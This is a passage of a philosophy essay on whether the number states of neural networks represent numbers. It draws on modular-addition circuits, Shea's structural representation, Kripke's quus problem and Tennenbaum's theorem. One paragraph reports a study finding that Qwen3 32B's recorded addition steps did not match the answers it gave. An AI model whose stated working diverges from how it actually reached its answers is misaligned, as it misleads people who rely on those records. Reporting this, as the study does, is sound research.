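
and the only solution is *x* = 7 and *y* = 5. If *x* stood for 8, the accepted answer to the first problem would be wrong. So different successes can distinguish the states from one another, and "7 + 5 = 12" differs in content from other true sums because it has different parts.

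This is a good reply to the problem of necessary truths, but it assumes that the outputs already have a meaning. If we relabel inputs and outputs in the same way, for instance by multiplying every number by 14, both sums stay correct. Papineau makes a similar point about beliefs and desires. If we swap what the names refer to in the same way in both, true beliefs will still lead to satisfied desires. Success therefore rules out none of the 112 labellings unless the checker's own labels already have a meaning.

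### Matching a token or being right about a number

The equations also depend on the assumption that the checker accepts 14 because 14 is the sum. Training can be described more simply. The computer stores a token for each pair in the training set, and the network succeeds when it gives that token its highest score. On this description, the output state for 100 + 50 means something like "the accepted token is 37". That is a contingent truth, because the experimenters could have stored a different token, so the token reading escapes the problem of necessary truths.

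The view also fits how training works. Training adjusts the weights by comparing the network's scores with the stored token, and this calculation would be the same whatever the token meant to the experimenters.

But the states a selection process produces are not always about what it rewards. Papineau points out that natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, while people want warmth, sex and chocolate. They keep eating chocolate after learning that it does not help them reproduce. Their desire is for chocolate, although it exists because such desires used to help people leave descendants. Similarly, a number state might have the function of tracking a remainder because this helps the network match the stored token. The comparison is limited, because people can eat chocolate without leaving more descendants, whereas the stored token always matches the remainder unless a label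 is wrong.

A better argument for numbers comes from the pairs without labels. A trained network answers nearly all of these correctly, and neither luck nor a list of past matches between tokens explains why. The explanation has to mention that the labels follow a rule, most obviously addition modulo 113. However, one can also state this rule as moves around a ring of 113 tokens, without mentioning numbers. The explanation requires the pattern, which is already in the table of tokens. A structuralist may reply that remainders are nothing more than this pattern. That is fair, but a state that represents the table would still differ from one that represents every system with the table's structure, and the network's successes so far depend only on the table.

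How the answers are used could decide between the two readings. In *Reflections on Wittgenstein on the Normativity of Arithmetic* (2025), Wright notes that people normally take elementary arithmetic to be both necessary and predictive of what happens in the world. For example, a host lays seven plates on one table and five on another, and tells the cook to prepare twelve meals. If the host had said eleven, one guest would have had no meal. Her success depends on whether she added correctly and on how many plates and guests there are, which could have been different, and there is no stored token that her answer has to match.

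If a network's answers controlled the number of meals, and its training depended on whether everyone ate, we could not describe its success as matching a token. An automatic verifier that computes an answer's value, and so accepts "12", "twelve" and "24/2" alike, is an intermediate case, because it tests for something many strings share but its result still depends on written symbols. The small modular networks had neither kind of check. Each training pair had one accepted token, and the network's answer had no other use. If success alone fixes content, their training history therefore gives little reason to prefer contents about numbers to contents about tokens.

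### Content that a system cannot yet use

A success-based account may also give states too little content. Suppose a walker can follow the paths on a map but cannot read its contour lines. Later she learns to read them and uses the same map to avoid a steep climb. Her abilities have changed but the map has not, so the map seems to have shown the slope all along.

A representation has unexploited content when it has content that the system containing it cannot currently use. In *Representation and Unexploited Content*, Cummins, Blackmon and colleagues (2006) argue that any theory of content adequate for cognitive science must allow for such content, and that teleosemantics, which bases content on function, cannot. They suspect that philosophers have overlooked it partly because they tend to think of representation as reference.

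In the embedding circles, for example, the positions of 100 and 50 determine the two numbers' difference as well as their sum. A network that has only learned to add cannot output the difference. Suppose we freeze the embeddings and train new later layers to subtract. On the view of Cummins and colleagues, the embeddings already represented the difference before this training, which would explain why the new layers can learn subtraction without any change to the embeddings.

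A function theorist can give the same explanation without calling the embeddings' structure content. Later processing could use that structure, just as tree rings had a structure before any botanist counted them. Until some part of the network has the function of using differences, nothing would count as its getting a difference wrong. This would not be a problem for Cummins, since on his theory error arises only when a system applies a representation to a target. But the function theorist's answer is better for anyone who wants content to determine when a state is accurate.

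Sums that no checker has tested are different, because the network can use the states involved immediately. Suppose 100 + 50 had no label in training. If only states that had already led to an accepted answer had functions, the state for this sum would have no content, and 38 would be no more of a mistake than 37. Function theorists do not have to define functions so narrowly. Papineau says that selection favours the ability to form a type of belief. Mann and Pain likewise argue that teleosemantics depends on mappings that functions define, not merely on which states have occurred together with which conditions. A bee can dance in a direction that no bee has danced before, and the dance still indicates where to fly, because the rule that connects dances with directions covers the new dance.

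Training shaped the states for 100 and 50 separately, in pairs that did have labels. The neurons that combine these states were used for thousands of labelled pairs. If the network handled all these pairs by one general method, that method gives the new state a content, and 38 is a mistake even if nobody ever checks it.

The reply fails for a network that has only memorised its training pairs. It too agrees with the checker on every labelled pair, but it has stored each answer separately, so its past successes give no content to its output for 100 + 50. A network that groks usually goes through a stage like this. The memorising network and the grokked one can have the same record of accepted answers, but their states combine differently. The function theorist therefore has to appeal to how the states combine to extend content to untested sums, and also has to say which rule they follow when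 several rules fit all the labelled pairs.

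## The view that structure must be used to fix content

A grokked network gets its answers by a general method that depends on how its number states are arranged. In Shea's theory, this kind of dependence can help fix content when the arrangement corresponds to something, the system's processing responds to the arrangement, and the correspondence helps explain why the system succeeds.

### The rat's map and Shea's definitions

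Shea's main example is the map in the rat's hippocampus, where "place cells" for neighbouring spots tend to activate one another. When the rat is resting or about to set off, the cells fire in sequences that match routes it has taken or is about to take. Shea supposes, in line with several models of the hippocampus, that the rat finds a short route to food by picking the shortest sequence. The rat would then be using a relation between cells (one activates another) as a stand-in for a relation between spots (one is near the other). If it only learned to press a lever whenever a certain cell fired, it would be using that cell but not its relations to other cells.

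To state the theory exactly, let *V* be a relation among vehicles, such as co-activation, and *H* a relation among other items, such as nearness. Write *f*(*v*) for the item that a mapping assigns to the vehicle *v*. There is a structural correspondence between *V* and *H* if, for any vehicles *v*₁ and *v*₂,

*V*(*v*₁, *v*₂) if and only if *H*(*f*(*v*₁), *f*(*v*₂))

The definition extends to relations with more places, such as addition. Shea then adds conditions in two stages:

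- A structural correspondence is *exploitable* if the system's processing responds systematically to *V*, and if *H* and the items it relates matter to the system's tasks.
- It is *unmediated explanatory* if it is exploitable and directly helps explain how the system performs its tasks, by way of an algorithm that works on the vehicles and *V*.

The tasks, which Shea calls task functions, are outcomes that a system reliably reaches from different starting points and that natural selection, learning from feedback or something similar has reinforced. Getting to the food is one such outcome for the rat. When a correspondence meets all these conditions, *V*(*v*₁, *v*₂) represents that *H*(*f*(*v*₁), *f*(*v*₂)), so the co-activation of two cells represents that their spots are close together. Shea allows that states can also have content in other ways, including through correlation.

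The word "unmediated" means that the closest match does not automatically determine content. If co-activation matched differences in light intensity better than it matched distances, it would still represent distances, because light could help explain the rat's success only through its connection with places.

The theory also answers Newman's objection without relying on researchers' interests. The system's processing restricts the relations among vehicles, and its tasks restrict the relations among the things represented. The theory is promising for numbers because it does not require every vehicle to have contact with what it represents. If a new cell joined the network of place cells, Shea thinks it could represent a spot through its connections alone, even if it had never responded to that spot.

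### Correspondences that a system does not use

Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so we can define a relation on the calls that matches this order. But the monkeys respond to each call separately, so the relation among the calls represents nothing. Each call represents a type of predator because it correlates with that predator.

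In the less obvious case of honeybee dances, the angles between dances match the angles between directions, but Shea argued in 2014 that bees do not use this correspondence, because a bee follows one dance at a time and does not compare it with others. He calls the dances an *organised* system of signs. The organisation is useful because a slightly inaccurate dance still sends bees in roughly the right direction, but he reserves "structural representation" for cases where a relation between vehicles itself represents a relation.

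Shea also requires that a relation exist before the system can make use of it. This excludes relations that exist only because of how later processing reacts to the symbols. For example, a look-up table might give similar reactions to two symbols. If that similarity were enough to count as a relation between them, arbitrary relations would count again.

Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski made a related point about simple detectors in 2017, which Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, explains with a thermostat whose metal strip grows longer as the room gets warmer. If we scrambled the lengths, so that the coldest temperature produced the longest strip, the thermostat would still work as long as each length triggered the right response, so the match between the order of lengths and the order of temperatures contributes nothing. Artiga, in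 *Understanding Structural Representations*, credits Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, along with Shea, with a general test. If a system uses a correspondence between relations, its performance should improve when the match is made closer and suffer when it is made looser.

Cummins's model car passes this test. A pin runs along a slot cut in a card, and the sideways position of the slot steers the wheels. As the car moves forward, its wheels pull the card along by a matching amount, so the bends in the slot reach the pin when the car reaches the bends in the track. Shea counts this as a used correspondence because the car uses distances on the card to keep track of its position. If the car constantly detected where it was and looked up what to do there, it would not be using those distances.

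A child who learns to count acquires a similar resource. At first, "one", "two" and "three" are unrelated sounds. Once the child has memorised the sequence, each word tends to bring the next to mind, and the child can use this relation as a stand-in for the relation between a number and its successor.

### Two questions for language models

Williams turns Shea's conditions into two questions about language models. The first, causal sensitivity, is whether later processing responds to a relation among the model's states. The second, success relevance, is whether the model's success depends on how well that relation matches its supposed target.

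Changing one state and observing a different output does not show that a model is causally sensitive to relations between states, since it may be responding to that state alone. Williams finds better evidence in a study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick of models that name capital cities. In some layers, the models add a certain vector to the state for Poland, which moves the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector to the state for China moves the output towards "Beijing". The vector has a similar effect on different states, which suggests that the models respond to a relation between states. The evidence is incomplete, as the added vector had no effect in 37% of cases.

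Success relevance depends on the model's task, which Williams looks for in its training. Pre-training adjusts the weights to make the actual next token in a text more likely, so a false continuation that is common in the text counts as a success. Many models are then trained on human feedback. People compare answers for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and a second network learns to predict their preferences and supplies the reward. At this stage, an answer's meaning and truth affect which dispositions survive. Williams concludes that a model with only pre-training has the task of predicting likely tokens, while one also trained on human feedback can have the task of giving true answers.

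The same problem can therefore have different standards of success. In an essay about George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the most likely continuation of "2 + 2 =" may be 5, and a pre-trained model succeeds by writing it. If that model is then trained on feedback for correct sums, it could fail by giving 5 to someone who wants to know the answer.

Pre-trained models may still represent more than text. Williams imagines a model that imitates someone who knows little geography by first working out the true capital and then adjusting its answer. Its final task would concern tokens, but one of its intermediate steps would use a correspondence with real countries and capitals. A model could likewise work out the correct sum before imitating someone who is bad at arithmetic.

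### The network with modulus 113

For the adding network, causal sensitivity requires more than a response to each number state separately. A thermostat's strip is in one state at a time, and we can list what each state does. We can't do this for the network, because the effect of one state depends on the other. The state for 100 leads to 37 when paired with the state for 50, and to 38 when paired with the state for 51. But a table of all 12,769 pairs would give the same outputs without using any arrangement of the states, so we also need to know whether the arrangement makes a systematic difference.

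On the Clock description, the network uses the circular arrangement of its number states. In a version of the network with a single circle of frequency 1, an experimenter could create a new state halfway between those for 100 and 101. Combining it with the state for 50 would give a total, modulo 113, halfway between 37 and 38, and the Clock formula would give those two answers equal scores. A lookup table would have no entry for the new state. Nanda and colleagues replaced most of their network's neurons with wave formulas without losing accuracy, which is good evidence that later processing responds to positions on the circles and does not just store a separate response for each pair of numbers.

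It is harder to decide whether this makes the states a structural representation in Shea's strict sense. He warns that a step in a computation is not itself a representation of a relation. For example, the brain may use the difference between the angles of the two eyes to work out an object's distance. The difference then represents that distance, not a relation between the eyes' directions. Similarly, the network can turn the states for 100 and 50 into a state for 37 without representing that these numbers are related by addition. The number states might then be organised signs, like bee dances.

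A comparison with Cummins's car supports the opposite conclusion. Just as the car advances its card by the distance it travels, the Clock starts at the position for 100, turns by the angle for 50 and arrives at the position for 37. The final weights then compare the total with the position of each possible answer. The comparison is persuasive if the network has an inner circle with one position for each sum, but researchers still dispute whether it does.

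Success relevance is easier to establish from the formula than from experiments. On a single circle of frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are about 3.2 degrees apart. If the state for 100 were 2 degrees too far round, the total for 100 + 50 would lie at 119.9 degrees instead of 117.9. That is closer to 38, at 121.1 degrees, than to the correct answer, 37, so the network would get the sum wrong. With more circles, the others might outweigh a small error on one. Nanda and colleagues deleted whole waves, but a more direct test would shift the states gradually and measure the loss of accuracy.

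The Pizza algorithm shows why we need to ask both whether a network's processing is sensitive to a relation and whether that relation explains its correct answers. The Pizza's scores depend on the distance between the two inputs on the circle, but this distance explains the network's errors, not its correct answers. On Shea's theory, causal sensitivity to the distance therefore does not make the distance represent anything.

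The theory answers one part of the puzzle about 100 + 50. Of the 12,769 pairs, 6,328 have an ordinary sum of 113 or more, and for these the accepted answer is the remainder after division by 113, not the sum. Correspondence with addition modulo 113 explains the network's success on every pair, while correspondence with ordinary addition would explain it on only about half. So if the states represent numbers at all, they represent remainders, and 37 is correct. The same is true of the inputs, because the network never uses the fact that 100 is larger than 50.

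All 112 labellings that preserve addition still explain the network's success equally well. Shea accepts that when several correspondences are equally explanatory, content is indeterminate between them, so he could say that nothing in the circle determines which state stands for 1. The accepted tokens also form a table with exactly the structure of addition modulo 113. As Williams notes, an experiment can distinguish two targets only if their structures differ somewhere, so it could not distinguish these tokens from the numbers.

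### GPT-J and the role of attention

The best evidence of causal sensitivity in GPT-J is that the helix also worked for numbers that Kantamneni and Tegmark left out when fitting it. So the effect of a number state depends on its position in the whole arrangement. It is less certain how the model responds to the relation between two number states in one problem, because nobody has shown how its neurons combine the two helices.

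Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that attention makes such relations available. An attention head compares two vectors by taking their dot product, which, for vectors of a given length, is larger the more closely they point in the same direction. The result depends on the relation between the vectors, so later processing can use that relation, which would otherwise remain implicit. Mallory contrasts this with recurrent networks, which compress earlier input into a single state and have no operation for comparing embeddings.

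Mallory distinguishes three formats of representation. In a nominal format, the vehicles have no meaningful structural relation to their contents, as with the interchangeable input lists of the small adding networks. In an analogue format, such as the circles and the helix, the arrangement of the vehicles mirrors an arrangement of contents. An analogue format becomes a structural one only when some computation acts on the relations between vehicles. Mallory once defined both analogue and structural formats by a partial isomorphism, but now agrees with Corey Maley that homomorphism is better, since two vehicles may represent the same thing.

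Neurons, rather than attention, probably make the relations between number states usable in addition. The constant-attention network of Zhong and colleagues added correctly without computing dot products between embeddings, because its neurons responded to how the two embeddings were related. In GPT-J, attention brings the two states together, but neurons do most of the combining. Mallory's claim that networks need an operation like the dot product is therefore too strong if it excludes the operations neurons can perform on two vectors at once.

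For success relevance, GPT-J's task is to predict tokens, because it was only pre-trained. Kantamneni and Tegmark counted correct sums instead. The difference hardly matters for a plain problem such as 23 + 45, where 68 is both the correct sum and the most likely continuation. Williams raises the same issue about Chen and colleagues (2023), who moved two pre-trained models' states for cities towards or away from positions that matched the cities' true coordinates. Moving the states away greatly reduced the number of correct answers about countries, and moving them closer slightly increased it. Williams points out that the proper measure for these models was how probable the answer was, not whether it was true.

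An equivalent experiment on the helix would show whether GPT-J's success depends on how well its number states match arithmetic. The existing interventions don't test this, because they measure how much of the effect of the model's own states each code reproduces. Even the shuffled helix is hard to interpret, because fitting a helix to numbers in random order also destroys most of the information about each number. A better test would bend the helix so that the states for 60 to 69 were still distinct but too close together, and check whether the model made more errors on those numbers.

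### Whether used structure makes a state a representation

Facchin doubts that a system's use of a correspondence makes its states representations at all. He relies on William Ramsey's "job description challenge", which is to explain what a state does in a system that makes it function as a representation. The position of a gun's firing pin indicates whether someone has pulled the trigger, but calling the pin a representation adds nothing to an explanation of how the gun works. Facchin thinks the same is true of detectors in general.

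He criticizes an account by Gładziejewski with four conditions. A vehicle must be structurally similar to its target, the system must use the similarity to guide action, the vehicle must be able to work without causal contact with the target, and the system must be able to detect the vehicle's errors. The trained adding network would fail the last condition because it cannot check its answers; only the training procedure compared them with labels.

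Facchin argues that even simple devices can meet all four conditions. He imagines a smoke detector on a ceiling, in a place where fires also leave toxic fumes near the floor. The detector cannot sense the fumes, so an engineer adds a capacitor that charges while the fire burns and keeps the alarm ringing after the fire is out. A longer fire produces both more charge and more fumes. With a timer and a heat-sensitive strip, the device can also cancel false alarms, but the capacitor still only acts as a battery.

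The weak point is the claim that the device uses a structural similarity. Facchin says that a detector's states must occur in the same order as the states they indicate, or the system will malfunction, and that vervets' calls must likewise follow the order in which predators appear. But if each call is right when it occurs, the calls will already be in the right order. No vervet has to respond to the order, and no part of the smoke detector compares one charge with another. These cases therefore do not meet Shea's condition that processing responds to a relation among vehicles. The adding network does meet it on the Clock description, because the positions of two states together determine the answer.

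This reply does not remove Facchin's broader worry. The network's weights and some trigonometry explain why it outputs the token for 37. The correspondence with addition helps explain why it also gives the accepted answer for pairs that had no label in training. However, the match between charge and fumes also helps explain why the smoke detector works, so explaining success isn't enough to show that "representation" is the right word. Someone who denies that the capacitor represents fumes must appeal to how the network uses relations.

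Artiga thinks that critics and defenders often talk past each other because "using a structural correspondence" can mean several things. He gives five definitions, each adding a condition to the one before. The last column of the table shows how they apply to the small adding network.

| Condition added | Artiga's example | Adding network |
|---|---|---|
| The correspondence explains how the system uses its states | A cricket's on–off cell for bat sounds | Yes |
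| The system also uses relations among the states | A bee's learned link between a colour and nectar | Yes, if it adds by angles |
| Some component responds to those relations | Neurons that detect when two others fire together | Yes, on the Clock description |
| The system performs several mathematical operations on the states | An insect that compares a remembered view with the present one | Unclear, as it only adds numbers but multiplies coordinates to do so |
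| The system uses the states when current input is not driving them | The rat's place cells | No |

Artiga argues that the weaker definitions include mechanisms too simple to be clear cases of representation. The stricter ones exclude them, but the remaining cases may then be clear because of the added conditions. We might regard the rat's map as a clear case because the rat can use it to plan ahead, not because of any structural correspondence. Artiga also doubts that the added conditions belong together. For example, a biological clock is a simple detector of time, yet it can run for days without outside input.

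These reasons should lead anyone who appeals to used correspondences to say which kind of use they mean. They are less damaging to Shea's theory of content, because Artiga is asking what makes something a clear case of representation and accepts that correspondences can help explain success. Planning ahead may explain why the rat's map is such a convincing example, but it does not determine which distances the map represents. Shea still needs the correspondence between the cells and the spots to determine that.

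## Whether a finite circuit can be about the natural numbers

A network that adds perfectly modulo 113 always gives the right remainder. If we read its answers as ordinary sums, though, 6,328 of the 12,769 are wrong, because each first input *a* gives a wrong sum with *a* of the possible second inputs, and 1 + 2 + … + 112 = 6,328.

The count is evidence that the network's states represent remainders, but they might still be about the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on without end) less directly. The map from natural numbers to remainders is a homomorphism, so when the network answers 100 + 50 with 37, it correctly gives one property of 150, its remainder when divided by 113.

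### Merging numbers or stopping short

A device's cyclic structure doesn't settle whether it represents a total badly or a remainder well. An old car's five-wheel odometer returns to 00000 after 100,000 kilometres, and a clock returns to twelve every twelve hours. We call the odometer misleading after it rolls over, but we don't call the clock misleading at one in the afternoon, because people use the odometer to find the total distance and the clock only to find the time of day.

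Requiring only a homomorphism from the natural numbers is also too weak. Odd and even form an image with two members, in which odd plus odd is even. Sending every number to 0 gives an image with one member, in which every sum is 0 + 0 = 0. If representing such an image were enough for representing the natural numbers, a device with a single state could do it. A state for "odd" is better described as classifying numbers than as representing any particular one. In the same way, the network's state for 37 might classify 37, 150 and 263 together.

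Every finite system has this problem in some form. Suppose each natural number has one of finitely many states, and adding the states always matches adding the numbers. Then some two numbers *m* < *n* must share a state. Adding 1 to both gives another pair that shares a state, and so on, so from *m* onwards the states repeat every *n* − *m* numbers. Remainders modulo 113 repeat every 113 numbers, starting from 0. A system with states for 0, 1, 2 and "many" repeats from 3 onwards, because many plus one is still many. A finite system can instead give each number its own state up to some limit, but then sums above that limit have no state.

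### What the line adds to the helix

The helix code in GPT-J distinguishes the numbers from 0 to 99. Its circles have periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, so together they repeat every 100 numbers and on their own could not distinguish 5 from 105. A model with only these circles would be doing arithmetic modulo 100, although this would not show while the answers stayed below 100. When Feucht and colleagues copied sums between prompts in Llama, some answers were exactly 100 too high, as one would expect if the copied part consisted mainly of circles.

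The line has no period, so it can separate 37 from 137 and 237. The circle of period 100 already determines the last two digits, so the line is needed only to distinguish between numbers that share those digits. Since these numbers are 100 apart, any error of less than 50 is harmless. This is much easier than adding on the line alone, which Kantamneni and Tegmark found unreliable. If such a line continued forever, the code would have a separate state for every natural number.

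In GPT-J the line does not continue smoothly past 99, because the model's states jump at 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that many of the neurons that act on the output raise and lower the scores of possible answers with period 200, perhaps to separate 0–99 from 100–198. But adding a circle of period 200 would only double the joint period, so 37 would share its position with 237. In any case, most of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were off by 10 rather than 100, with 45.7% being 10 too low and 27.9% being 10 too high.

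An infinite line would also need unlimited precision. GPT-J's state at each token has 4,096 entries. With 16 bits per entry, there are at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different states, a number with 19,729 digits. That is more than anyone will ever need, but the code must still either stop at some number or give different numbers the same state.

Training data can fail to determine the rule long before a network runs out of states. Fu and colleagues trained networks on every pair of numbers whose sum is at most 999. They note that these problems have the same answers modulo 1000 and modulo 1111, since no sum is large enough to wrap round. The answers also match ordinary addition. The three rules give different answers only on problems outside the training set, such as 700 + 600, which is 1,300 in ordinary addition, 300 modulo 1000 and 189 modulo 1111. The representations the networks learned varied with the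 training procedure and the random starting weights. With modulus 113, by contrast, about half of all the problems wrap round, so the modulus can be inferred from the labels.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke raised a more general version of this problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). We think of learning to add as grasping a rule that settles the answers to sums we have never considered. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* notes that Kripke's sceptic calls this the whole point of grasping a rule. The sceptic asks what fact about a person could make it true that she grasped one rule and not another.

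Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, gives the standard example. Suppose you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, you answer 125. The sceptic suggests that by "+" you have always meant a different function, *quus*:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

All your past answers fit quus as well as plus. If you meant quus, you should now answer 5 when asked for 68 plus 57. The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, but doubts that anything about you made "+" stand for plus. You can't reply that you told yourself to go on in the same way, because you gave yourself "only a finite number of examples" of the function, as Kripke puts it in a passage that Sider quotes in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*.

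Kripke rejects the view that you meant plus because you were disposed to give the sum of any two numbers. Dispositions are finite too, he argues, since some numbers are so long that you would die before taking them in. People are also disposed to make mistakes, so if dispositions fixed meaning, a person who regularly forgot to carry would never be wrong, because she would mean some other function. And a disposition determines what you will answer, but the question was what you ought to answer.

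Another reply is that by "+" you mean the function that a certain adding machine computes. Kripke answers that the machine, like you, is finite and accepts only numbers up to a certain size. Its gears can also slip and its wires can melt. We can call a melted wire a breakdown only if we know what the designer intended or how to interpret the machine's program, and the sceptic can ask whether the designer meant plus or quus.

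Part of this argument fails for a network whose circuit we know. We can run a modulus-113 network on all 12,769 problems. Any quus-like alternative to modular addition on those inputs would differ on at least one of them, so running them all would reveal the difference. This leaves no untested cases if we interpret the network as adding remainders. The sceptic can still raise the problem for natural numbers. We could also describe the table of results as a function that agrees with plus when the sum is below 113 and otherwise gives 113 less than the sum. Nothing determines how that function treats inputs above 112, because the network has no tokens for them.

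Kripke's point about breakdowns still holds too. If damage makes the network answer 38 to 100 + 50, its new weights describe a working circuit just as completely as its old ones did. The standard that makes 38 a mistake therefore has to come from something other than the weights, such as training.

Knowing the circuit helps identify which rule a network follows when several rules fit all its labelled pairs, a problem that success-based accounts left open. A Clock circuit adds angles in the same way for every pair. A network that treated 68 + 57 as an exception would need an extra component to detect that pair, and researchers could look for one. This evidence covers only the inputs the network can take.

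The column method of addition taught in schools is a better case for the natural numbers. A device that carries it out needs only two internal states, "carry 0" and "carry 1". At each step it reads a pair of digits, starting from the right, writes one digit and sets its carry. It can add numbers of any length as long as something keeps supplying digits. To compute a function that matches addition up to a million digits and then differs, the device would have to detect that it had passed the millionth column, and two states are too few to count that far. The workings of a small finite device can therefore rule out infinitely many quus-like functions that fit its past answers.

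Kripke could object that this describes an ideal device that never wears out, and that we choose this idealisation because we already think the device is meant to add. The objection is fair about what the device is meant to do. But it leaves the sceptic with a weaker case, because the quus-like alternatives, unlike plus, require the device to start working differently at some point.

### Addition beyond the trained lengths

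A language model that had learned such a step and could repeat it should be able to add numbers longer than those it was trained on. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. They accept Kripke's conclusion that no finite set of correct answers establishes a rule, but they expect a model that has acquired addition to continue correctly with longer numbers, or at least to get worse gradually.

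Six pretrained models received further training on 50,000 addition problems, with numbers up to a certain length, and were then tested on longer numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy within that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30.2% | 0% | 0% |
| OPT-125M | 6 digits | 36.4% | 0% | 0% |
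| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Lucie 7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

Better number codes helped a good deal with slightly longer numbers, but much less beyond that. Barman and colleagues gave the three larger models extra number embeddings built from waves, and trained them to keep track of digits and carries. On numbers one or two digits longer than those in the addition training, accuracy rose to 73.4% in Qwen3 0.6B, 26.7% in Llama 3.2 1B and 33.6% in Lucie 7B. On numbers three or four digits longer, it was only about 10%, 0.1% and 8%. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe's accuracy on the last digit of the sum rose from 12.7%, barely above chance, to 84.8% after this training. A model can therefore have a clear periodic code for the last digit of a sum and still fail on almost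 every problem with numbers a few digits longer.

Marking each digit with its column helped more with these longer numbers. It raised Qwen3 0.6B's accuracy on numbers three or four digits longer from 0% to 34.2%. The marks contain no instructions for carrying. Barman and colleagues take the improvement as support for their view, because the marks supply something the training examples did not. The improvement also suggests that much of the original failure came from lining up the digits and not from adding them. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not fully separate these two abilities.

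Barman and colleagues also tested ten models, with 135 million to 70 billion parameters, on 214 pairs of school word problems. The problems in each pair have the same formula but different stories and numbers. Each model had to write the formula for one problem and then apply that formula to the other. Qwen3 32B wrote the right formula for 191 pairs. Using those correct formulas, it calculated the right answer for 181 pairs when the numbers were of ordinary size, but for only 90 when the largest number had 13 digits.

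The most revealing test gave the models the column method as a rule to apply repeatedly and required them to record the digits and the carry after every step. As the numbers grew from 5 to 35 digits, Qwen3 32B's accuracy fell from 90% to 39%, and that of Llama 3.1 70B fell from 82% to 0%. Qwen's recorded steps did not produce its answers. Even at five digits, only 24 of its 90 correct sums came with a correct record. For 55,900 + 40,560, it recorded steps that lead to 100,000, then gave the correct answer, 96,460. Its recorded carries were right about as often as if it had always written the same digit.

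These results are good evidence that the tested models do not add by one procedure that works at every length. They are not evidence about systems that can call a calculator or reason at length before answering, because Barman and colleagues provided no calculator and switched off Qwen's reasoning mode. Better results could not have answered Kripke either, because he would ask the same question about a model that had correctly added million-digit numbers.

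### People and the successor function

People are finite too, and few could add two 35-digit numbers in their heads, but we don't conclude that they mean something other than addition by "plus". With paper, a person can apply the column method to numbers she has never seen, and she can find and correct mistakes by rechecking the columns. She also accepts general statements about numbers, such as that every number has a successor, the number one greater.

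Gupta and Varma (2023), in *Understanding the Countably Infinite*, describe research in which children between four and seven were asked to name the successors of numbers they knew and explain whether every number has one. Children could do both only at about five and a half or six, well after they had learned to count sets of objects accurately. The best counters could count to about 100 on average, so the children drew a conclusion about all numbers from a short list.

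Gupta and Varma trained two kinds of small network to give the successors of the numbers from 0 to 98, holding back a fifth of the numbers for testing. In the count-list network, every number had its own input unit and output unit. This network got every training item right and every test item wrong in all 25 runs. The place-value network, which had separate units for the tens and ones digits, got 93% of the training items and 24% of the test items right.

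The count-list network's complete failure is less informative than it looks, because each number is the successor of only one other number. If 41 is held back, 42 is never a correct answer in training, so training only discourages the network from giving it. The place-value network doesn't have this problem, because "4" and "2" also appear in other answers. Its 24% is a modest result, but it supports Gupta and Varma's suggestion that the naming system helps children learn the successor function. Even when Gupta and Varma introduced the numbers gradually, from small to large, the network still did poorly on 81 to 99.

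The sentence "every number has a successor" is finite, but it is about infinitely many numbers because "every" generalises over them. A finite vehicle can therefore represent something about all the natural numbers without having a part for each one. Neither network has a state that plays the role this sentence plays for a child. Each position on the circles or the helix stands for at most a particular number or a class of numbers. If a language model represents the natural numbers as a whole, it more likely does so with the states it uses for general statements than with those it uses to add 37 and 25.

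### Non-standard numbers and Tennenbaum's theorem

General statements bring a further difficulty. Logicians usually state the laws of arithmetic as the Peano axioms, in a language that can generalise over numbers but not over sets of numbers. Systems other than the natural numbers also satisfy these axioms. We can show this by adding a new name, *c*, and the infinitely many statements *c* > 0, *c* > 1, *c* > 2 and so on. Any finite selection of these statements is true of the natural numbers if *c* is large enough. The compactness theorem then guarantees that some system satisfies all of them together with the axioms. In that system, called a non-standard model of arithmetic, *c* is larger than every natural number.

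If only the axioms fix what we are talking about, nothing makes our words refer to the ordinary numbers rather than to a non-standard model. Tennenbaum's theorem, from 1959, seems to offer a solution. Hermes and Kirst, in *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory*, state it as the claim that the standard model is the only countable model of the Peano axioms whose operations are computable. However we label the members of a countable non-standard model with ordinary numbers, no computer program can work out the label of every sum. Halbach and Horsten (2005), in *Computational Structuralism*, examine the proposal that this theorem helps explain how we pick out a single structure, by meaning the one in which we can compute.

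Button and Smith (2012), in *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem*, argue that it doesn't help to say that the standard model is the one in which we can compute, though this proposal looks well suited to networks, which do compute sums. The Big Questions' blog post *That Does Not Compute* (2012) summarises their reasoning as a dialogue with a doubter called Thoralf. He asks what a computation is and is told that it is a finite series of steps. He asks what "finite" means and is told that a finite series is one whose length is a standard natural number. He then asks which numbers are standard, so the explanation is circular.

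Every non-standard model of arithmetic begins with a copy of the ordinary numbers and adds them in the usual way, so 37 + 25 is 62 in all of them. A device that adds only numbers below some limit therefore fits every model equally well. The modulus-113 network fits none of them, because under the axioms 0 is not the successor of any number, but on the network's cycle 0 follows 112.

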